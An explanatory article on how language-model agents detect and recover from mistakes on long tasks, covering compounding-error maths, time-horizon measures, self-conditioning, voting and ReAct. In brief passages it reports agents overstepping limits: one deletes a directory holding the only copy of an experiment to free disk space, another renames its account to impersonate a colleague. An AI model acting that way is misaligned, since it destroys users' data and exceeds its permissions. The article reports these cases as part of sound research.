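# Replanning, reflection and error recovery in language-model agents on long tasks

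## What it means for an agent to recover from an error

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Most actions are tool calls, such as running a command, editing a file, querying a database or clicking on a web page. These agents write software, operate computers and analyse scientific data, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. An agent can make a mistake at any step, so the outcome often depends on how it responds to its mistakes.

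Error recovery means completing the task correctly after a mistake by the agent or a fault in the systems it uses. Replanning and self-reflection often help with this. In replanning, the agent changes the remaining steps of its plan because of something it observed while carrying them out. In self-reflection, the model writes an account of what went wrong and uses it in its next step or attempt.

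The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, assembles the model's input (its context), runs the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. Researchers differ on how much the harness matters. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and concluded that the harness, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) compared 27 papers on agent failures and found that extra scaffolding does not consistently make agents more reliable. Both findings can be true, because a harness can give the model a test result or a saved copy of its work, but each added component can also fail or mislead the model.

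### A wrong edit

Suppose a web shop's program has a function that converts a price from text to a number. The function treats a comma as a decimal point, so "1,250" comes out as 1.25, and a test that expects 1250 fails. A developer tells an agent to fix it.

1. The agent runs the failing test and reads the wrong value in the output.
2. It searches for code that uses the function and finds two places: the checkout page, and an importer for a German supplier's price list.
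3. It edits the function to delete every comma before converting the text.
4. It reruns the test, which passes.
5. It runs the importer, which finishes without an error message and writes new prices to the shop's database. German price lists use the comma as a decimal sign, so an article listed at "12,50" now costs 1,250 euros.
6. It runs the full set of tests, and one for the importer fails.

A trajectory is the complete record of such a run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a trajectory into steps, each made up of a thought, an action and an observation. In step 3, the thought might be that commas separate thousands, the action is the edit, and the observation is the editor's confirmation.

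Step 3 is also the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues define a step as an error if it commits the agent to something, is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that moment, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The edit qualifies because the search in step 2 had already turned up the German importer. If the agent had seen no sign of the importer, the edit would have been wrong only in hindsight and would not count as an error. Human annotators can apply this definition fairly consistently. Their agreement on which step was the first error had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the definition does not fit every run. In about 43% of the runs that failed their task, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

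In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) borrow three terms from dependable computing. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. In the price example, the fault is the edit. The resulting errors are in the code, the database and the agent's own context, which now holds the assumption that a comma always separates thousands. A failure occurs only if the agent hands over the shop in that state.

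An agent has to recover between the fault and the failure, and that interval can be long. In 88 failed question-answering runs by teams of agents, Wang and colleagues placed the median fault 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. These figures are rough because an AI model, Claude, annotated the runs, and no human has yet checked a sample of its annotations.

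The failing test in step 6 is an explicit error because the output shows that something is wrong. The error in step 5 is silent. The importer finishes cleanly, but the prices are wrong and nothing in the output shows it, so an agent that stopped there would report success.

### The four jobs of recovery

To get from step 6 to a working shop, the agent has to do four things.

The agent must first notice that something is wrong, which the failing test makes easy. Then it must find the cause. The test points to the importer, but that code is fine, and the fault is three steps back in a different file. Next, the agent must choose a new course, such as making the function account for the country's number format. Finally, it must repair the damage. Correcting the function doesn't change the prices already in the database, so the agent has to restore those separately.

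Research on self-correction in plain question answering usually covers three jobs. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 study that split them into detection, localization and correction. Agents also need a fourth, repairing the effects of their actions, because those actions change things outside the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier point in its memory would have ended the wait, but the account would have kept its new name.

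Agents sometimes notice a mistake and still fail the task, or overlook it and succeed. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs by models from several families, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. In software-engineering tasks, the agents' own reasoning overlooked the mistake 76% of the time, yet they still solved the task 72% of the time. In tasks at a computer terminal, the agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback, because software tests can expose an error and confirm its repair, while the terminal tasks offered less of both kinds of feedback. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

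Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and 34 contained some response to a problem, usually a retry or a new plan. None of those responses fully removed the damaged state. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a run whose agent repaired everything would probably have succeeded and so would not have been in the sample. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form. In the price example, the agent might rewrite the importer while still assuming that commas separate thousands.

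Studies define recovery differently. For Rahman and colleagues, a run recovers if it solves the task despite its first mistake. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which tested computer-use agents including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a computer-use version of GPT-5.4, uses a stricter and narrower target. A second agent, built on the same model, deliberately steers the run off course, and the first agent must return to the state before the disturbance. An agent that reverts the edit, restores the old prices and stops has recovered in the second sense but not the first, because the original test still fails. An agent that fixes the function but leaves the wrong prices in the database has recovered in the first sense, provided the benchmark checks only the tests. Recovery rates from the two kinds of study therefore cannot be ranked together.

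### Open and closed loops

An agent can't start any of the four jobs until it looks at what its actions did. Control engineers call a system open-loop if it follows a fixed plan without checking the results, and closed-loop if it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. An open-loop agent in the web shop would decide at the start to edit the function, run the importer and report that it had finished, and would do all three whatever the tests showed. An agent can also fall between the two, for example by carrying out five steps and then checking the results.

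Roboticists were working on error recovery half a century ago. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a program that carried out plans for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. For each point in a plan, the program kept a minimal list of facts that had to be true for the remaining steps to work. Before every action, it checked these lists against the robot's current record of its surroundings, working backwards from the goal. If the goal was already met, it stopped. Otherwise it carried out the latest step whose listed facts were all true, skipping any earlier steps that had become unnecessary. If no list held, it called the planner again. In the paper's example, the robot must push three boxes together using a map that misplaces one box and shows a closed door as open. The robot corrects the map when it finds no box at the mapped position,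 omits a push it no longer needs, and gets around the closed door by going through two others.

Monitoring and replanning were already familiar when Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do* (1987) that dividing a robot's control into a plan and its execution was probably a mistake, whether or not the execution was monitored. He wanted tight feedback loops between sensing and action, with no explicit plan. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), robots built on Brooks's principles moved quickly and avoided obstacles well, but there is no record of the most ambitious one, a soda-can collector called Herbert, completing its full task flawlessly. The design that became standard combined a fast feedback layer, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them that responds when a step turns out badly. Gat also argued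 that since nobody can build components that never fail, engineers should build components that detect their own failures, so that another part of the system can respond. The same rule applies to software agents. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, had meanwhile proposed studying agents in real software environments such as operating systems and databases, where language-model agents now do much of their work.

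Three families of methods let these agents use feedback at different points. Interleaved reasoning and acting, as in ReAct, is meant to let the model adjust at the next step, because it reasons before each action and reads each result. In self-reflection, as in Reflexion, the model writes an account of a failed attempt, which is meant to improve the next one. Plan-and-execute methods with replanning are meant to keep the coherence of a plan made in advance while letting the agent revise it when a result contradicts it.

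### Success rate, pass^k and time horizon

Most evaluations of agents report a success rate, the share of attempts that solve the task. For work such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct answer, *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, which suits programming tasks where a test can identify a successful attempt. If an agent solves a task in three out of four attempts, half of the possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

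Two agents with the same success rate can differ widely on pass^k, the chance of solving a task on all k attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of solving every task on each attempt has a pass^8 of about 17%. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 80%.

Time horizon measures the length of task an agent can handle. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, times them, and has the agent attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve of the agent's success against the human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. This figure describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish the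 tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Newer models are starting to exceed what the tasks can measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly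 and getting harder to measure.

None of these measures show whether an agent succeeded by avoiding mistakes or by repairing them. Suppose two agents fail only when a mistake goes unrepaired. The first makes a mistake in 20% of its runs and never repairs one. The second makes a mistake in 80% of its runs and repairs three quarters of them. Both succeed 80% of the time. If m is the share of runs with a mistake and r the share of those that the agent repairs, the success rate is 1 − m + mr, so many pairs of m and r give the same result. The difference matters when a tool fails in every run. The first agent then solves nothing, while the second still solves 75%, assuming it handles outside faults as well as its own mistakes. Pass^k does not show this difference either. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench repeats its tasks without introducing faults, so an agent can be consistent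 there just because it faced none.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across tasks cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Several analysts found that the time-horizon curve fits a falling risk, which might suggest that agents settle in or correct themselves. But the same curve can arise if the risk within each task is constant and some tasks are riskier than others.

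Whether an agent needs to recover from errors or avoid them to score well also depends on the benchmark. *TraceGraph* (2026) compared successful with unsuccessful runs and found that success at editing code repositories required recovering after failed tests, wrong files or bad edits. On two tool-use benchmarks, τ²-bench and MCPBench, success seemed to depend instead on preventing risky changes. A high score on benchmarks like these is therefore weak evidence that an agent can repair its errors.

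An agent can pass a benchmark task without repairing damage it caused. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

To observe recovery directly, researchers have to read the trajectories or introduce errors themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a small reading of 31 failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model more often adapted to a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed. To test recovery from an introduced error, researchers could start an agent in the web shop just after step 5, with the bad edit in the code and the wrong prices in the database, and then check whether it has fixed both.

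## How errors build up over many steps, and what recovery is worth

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks, because every step is another chance to make one. A short calculation shows how fast failures build up and how much repairing mistakes helps.

### A formula for compounding errors

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e, never repairs one, and fails the task if it makes any. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − e, so the chance of getting all n steps right is

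(1 − e)^n

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error and any error causes failure, an agent will complete a 500-step task only about 0.7% of the time (0.99^500).

Now suppose the agent notices a mistake with probability d, and repairs a mistake it has noticed with probability r. It then removes a share dr of its mistakes. The chance that a step leaves an unrepaired mistake behind falls from e to e(1 − dr), and the chance of success becomes

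(1 − e(1 − dr))^n

The table applies this formula to an agent with an error rate of 1%.

| Mistakes noticed (d) | Noticed mistakes repaired (r) | Success over 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.7% | 69 |
| 30% | 90% | 2.6% | 95 |
| 30% | 100% | 3.0% | 99 |
| 90% | 90% | 39% | 364 |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 3,483 |

An agent that notices only 30% of its mistakes gains very little from being good at repairing them. Even perfect repair would raise its success rate only from 2.6% to 3.0%. The detection rate d and the repair rate r have the same effect in the formula, so an agent that noticed 90% of its mistakes and repaired 30% of those would do just as badly. But detection has to come first, because r covers the other three jobs of recovery, and none of them can start until the agent notices that something is wrong.

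Recovery multiplies the length of task an agent can handle by about 1/(1 − dr). This factor is about 5 when d and r are both 90% and about 50 when both are 99%, so most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, that every step is essential and that repairs require no resources. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, and the resulting errors can make the formula's estimate too high or too low.

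For the same average error rate, more runs finish without a mistake if the mistakes are concentrated in some of the runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs have no mistakes and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average is 1%, but about half of the runs complete 500 steps, compared with 0.7% if every run had a 1% error rate. Bunching is harmful when one mistake makes the next more likely, because the error rate climbs during the run.

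Many steps are not essential. An agent that opens the wrong file can often open another. If only one step in five can ruin the task, a 500-step task has 100 dangerous steps, and the success rate without repair is 37%. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved most tasks despite a mistake.

Repairs take extra steps, and the agent can make mistakes in those too, but this lowers its success rate only a little. If every repair attempt takes ten steps, the agent that notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes needs about 550 steps instead of 500, and its success rate drops from 39% to 35%. False alarms can do more harm, and an agent that raises too many can lose much of what it gains from catching real mistakes. Suppose the same agent also wrongly suspects 2% of its correct steps and breaks something in one out of ten of these needless repairs. Its success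 rate falls to 14%, before counting the extra steps.

### Ord's half-life

The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), applied it to METR's time-horizon data, which record how agents performed on 170 tasks of different lengths. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this chance of failure the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with task length:

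success = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. T50 works like a radioactive half-life, because each additional T50 of work halves the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the horizons for higher success rates. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 24 hours, its 80% horizon is about 7.7 hours and its 99% horizon is 21 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon ten times shorter.

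Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, which has one more adjustable parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weak, because an agent that repairs a fixed share of its mistakes also has a constant hazard rate. The lower rate gives it a longer half-life, but the curve has the same shape.

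Recovery changes the shape of the curve only if it gets better or worse during the task. An agent that writes tests early might catch more of its later mistakes. Its hazard rate would then fall, and it would do better on long tasks than its half-life predicts. If old mistakes instead spread through its files and context, repairs would get harder, and success on long tasks would fall faster than the half-life predicts.

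The people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but the observed rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the group mixed people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern even if each person has a constant hazard rate.

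In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the constant rate was probably wrong. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as

success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the Weibull formula is the same as the half-life formula. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for the AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours has a 35% chance of completing a 48-hour task, compared with 25% under the half-life formula. On short tasks it does worse than the half-life formula predicts, and its 99% horizon is about 75 seconds instead of 21 minutes. Ord cautioned that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

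A value of k below 1 can also come from mixing easier and harder tasks. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half 50%. The average success rate is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. Someone who read these figures as a single curve would think the hourly risk fell from 30% to 24% and then 19%, although it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises during each task.

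Repeated runs of the same task can show how much of the variation in success comes from the tasks themselves. An agent will fail a task every time if the task is too hard, but will solve it on some runs and fail it on others if failures occur at random during the work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* used the repeated runs in METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For some of the strongest models, including GPT-5, it found signs that the risk rises. But this result depends on the first steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps would be in a short one.

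### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model can be less likely to get the same steps right when they are part of a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested two open reasoning models on chains of small sums, in which each answer feeds into the next. A 48-step task began with the same 24 steps as a shorter task. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. For gpt-oss-20b, with tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 32 percentage points.

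The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b, even though they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to Qwen3-8B's prompt. Giving Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asking for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task brought its error rate back to that of a short task. The equivalent for an agent would be restarting from a checked intermediate result. The models used no tools in this experiment, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

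An agent's error rate can rise during a task because of the task's length and because of the agent's own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

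Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best in the first test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not count against later turns.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which points to the length of the conversation as one cause. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because a language model learns to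 produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation of many wrong answers is another wrong answer.

Larger models were less affected by task length, but they were no less affected by their own errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the share of wrong answers in it grew. In such models, an unrepaired mistake spoils the current result and also raises e for the steps that follow, so early repair is worth more than the compounding formula implies. The benefit may be smaller if the agent corrects its work but leaves the wrong answers in its context.

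Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train the models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The models' context also no longer includes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may treat each turn afresh. Deleting earlier history also helped non-reasoning models. Asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

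This is a real improvement, but the test made it easy to ignore old mistakes. The dictionary and all the words stayed in the conversation, so a model could recompute the total from the beginning. An agent that has overwritten prices in a database cannot restore them by ignoring what it did. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three benchmarks closer to real agent work: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), WebShop (online shopping) and GAIA (questions for general assistants).

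Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5 could complete up to 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

Small differences in accuracy per step can produce large gaps like these. If a model makes no repairs and gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p). Improving p from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of steps it can complete half the time from 69 to 693. On an ordinary test of short questions, the same improvement would be a gain of less than one percentage point.

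### What happens when tasks get longer

Adding numbers is far simpler than what most agents do. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in more realistic settings with the HORIZON benchmark. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents that used websites, used a command line, queried databases or controlled a simulated two-armed robot.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lengthened tasks in controlled steps. For command-line and database tasks, it inserted actions that no solution could skip, such as making a file read-only before making it writable. For web and robot tasks, it joined separate tasks. The project website gives the example of buying the cheapest red item and then posting a review. Web tasks went up to level 4, robot tasks to level 5, and command-line and database tasks to level 8.

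The length tests used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In every setting, success stayed fairly stable or declined slowly at the first length levels, then dropped sharply. The drop came earliest on web tasks and later on command-line and database tasks. Success fell fastest on the robot tasks. For example, an agent could reliably move a single coloured cube but failed completely when the task needed three moves in a row. Outside the robot tasks, the two models' scores were closer after the drop, as both were low.

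A plateau followed by a sharp drop fits an error rate that rises with length. With a constant error rate e, the success rate after n steps would be (1 − e)^n, which loses the most percentage points at the start. The curves do not give an error rate per step, though, because the levels are not equal units of work. One level adds one or two permission checks on the command line, and two or three filters in a database.

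Some of the drop may also be ordinary compounding. For the web and command-line tests, Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. But an agent that solved a task once might solve it only 80% of the time, and it would then complete four such tasks in a row 41% of the time.

An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven types. About 72.5% arose while the agent was carrying out the task, through bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment or earlier mistakes that built up. The rest involved limited memory, forgotten instructions and false assumptions. In one example of how mistakes build up, an agent creates a table but fails to exclude deleted records. Every later calculation uses the table, so all the totals are too high and nothing signals an error.

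The judge agreed well with a human annotator on 40 trajectories (Cohen's kappa of 0.84), but two human experts agreed less with each other (0.61), so the boundaries between the types are somewhat blurred. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to fix the main problems. Length curves from two models released in 2025 cannot establish that, particularly as stronger models have appeared since.

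In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested more models on a wider range of task lengths. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long each would take a person. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

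Individual models varied widely around the average. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 all solved 93% or 94% of the shortest tasks and 80% to 83% of the longest, while Mistral Nemo fell from 54% to 8%. The type of work also mattered. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed subtasks, the average software score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but the document score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Compounding depends more on the number of steps than on the hours a person would spend, and the two types of work differ in steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of that length needs 15 to 25.

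Khanal and colleagues report that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and they attribute this to errors that persist from one step to the next. Their figures only partly support this. They treat the second group of tasks as twice as long as the first and the third as four times as long, so a model that solves a share p of the shortest tasks should solve p^2 and p^4 of the others. Six of the ten models fell below the prediction in the second group, but eight were above it in the third. Qwen3 30B, which they use as an example, was one of the two exceptions, solving 22% where the formula predicts 33%. Average success did not fall further in the longest group.

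Khanal and colleagues found that agents failed earlier when tasks were longer. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They see this as more evidence of persistent errors, but the first part of a long task may also be harder than the first part of a short one, as in the experiment with chains of sums.

The harness also limited the agents' chances to recover. It stopped a run if the agent made the same tool call three times within six steps, and it capped how much text the model could read during a run. Some failures on long tasks may come from these limits. The second harness let agents save notes to a scratchpad and showed them the notes at every turn. On tasks longer than half an hour, this lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four. The notes took up steps and context that the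 agents needed for the task.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent starts to act incoherently. They flagged a run when the agent's choice of tools became unusually varied over five calls. On the longest tasks, this happened in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but almost never with the weaker models. Khanal and colleagues think that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes break down. But the measure is a poor guide to such breakdowns, because it misses an agent that keeps calling the same tool and can flag one that is sensibly trying other tools after a failure.

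### A million steps without a mistake

Another way to deal with compounding errors is to catch each mistake before it has any effect. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

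Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and asked it for one move at a time. Each call contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Since every call started fresh, earlier mistakes could not build up in the context.

The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

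p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The chance of getting the whole task right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. Suppose the model makes one mistake in 1,000 moves and the task takes 1,048,575 moves. With a single answer per move, it has practically no chance of finishing. If it instead samples answers for each move until one leads by two votes, its chance is 35%. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that to 99.9%.

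Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Voting lowers e in the compounding formula. The system votes before making each move, so a wrong answer that loses the vote is never carried out and needs no repair.

The method relies on small steps. If each call produces one move, the total cost of the calls grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the task's length. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, since independent answers rarely agree on a whole sequence. This may be why Sinha and colleagues got only a small benefit from majority voting in their adding task, where each vote covered the result of many steps.

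Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. To reduce this risk, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. When they kept the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Discarding those answers reduced the number of such moves. Some moves remained unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

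This works only if someone can divide the task into tiny steps in advance and each step needs only a little information. The right answer must also be more likely than any single wrong one, and the system must be able to tell when two answers agree. Converting a large set of records one at a time could meet these conditions, but debugging usually does not, because the agent often cannot know the next step until it has seen the result of the last one. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which agents also vote on how to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

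Voting can select a wrong answer when the right one is not the most likely. For example, if most of the web-shop agent's attempts at the price function delete every comma, that bad edit wins the vote.

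## Reasoning and acting in one loop, and what happens when a tool fails

Most agents rely on the result of each action to expose a mistake, rather than voting on which action to take. Researchers have broken tools on purpose to see how well agents cope. In these tests, agents that expect trouble usually recover from an error message that disappears on a second try, but they seldom recover from a wrong result that looks normal.

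### The ReAct loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described the design that most agents still follow. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting", which earlier work had mostly treated separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model wrote out its reasoning before answering but could not look anything up. Other systems let a model choose actions but did not have it reason in writing about what to do. ReAct puts both into one loop:

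1. The harness gives the model its context, which contains the task and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes a thought. In the web-shop example, this might be that the function seems to misread commas.
3. The model writes an action, such as a command to open the file.
4. The harness carries out the action and adds the result, or observation, to the context.
5. The model receives the longer context and continues from step 2, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

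In symbols, the context at step t is the record of observations and actions up to that point:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t)

The model acts as a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each possible action a_t in the context c_t. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of text. When the model chooses a piece of text, that text is added to the context, but nothing changes outside the conversation and no observation comes back.

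A thought can help only by changing what the model does later. The model can use one to split a goal into parts, keep track of what is finished, or note that a result was unexpected and the plan needs to change. A mistaken thought also stays in the context, where it can cause errors in later steps.

How often the model should think depends on the task. For answering questions, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action. For tasks with many simple actions, such as walking around a house and opening cupboards, they let it decide when to write one.

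### The original results

Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For their main tests, they put one to six worked examples in the prompt and did not train the model further. Each example recorded a person's thoughts, actions and observations while solving a similar task.

The largest gains came on tasks with many actions. In ALFWorld, the text-based household game, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. The choice of examples mattered, since the average over six ReAct prompts was 57%. In the WebShop shopping test, ReAct bought a suitable product 40% of the time, versus 30% without thoughts and 60% for human experts.

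On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly above acting without thoughts (25.7%) but below chain-of-thought reasoning with no access to Wikipedia (29.4%). When ReAct failed to answer within seven steps, the system could instead take a majority vote among 21 chain-of-thought answers. This raised the overall score to 35.1%, compared with 33.4% for voting alone.

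Yao and colleagues also read 200 question-answering runs, half from ReAct and half from chain of thought, with equal numbers of successes and failures. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures but none of the failures of ReAct, which had access to real information. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. One frequent pattern was a loop in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering.

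### Did the thoughts cause the gains?

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that ReAct's success came mainly from the worked examples. They changed the examples in the ALFWorld prompt, kept the tasks the same, and measured how often four models succeeded.

| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
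|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with text unrelated to the task | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Failed actions shown in place of advice | 43.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

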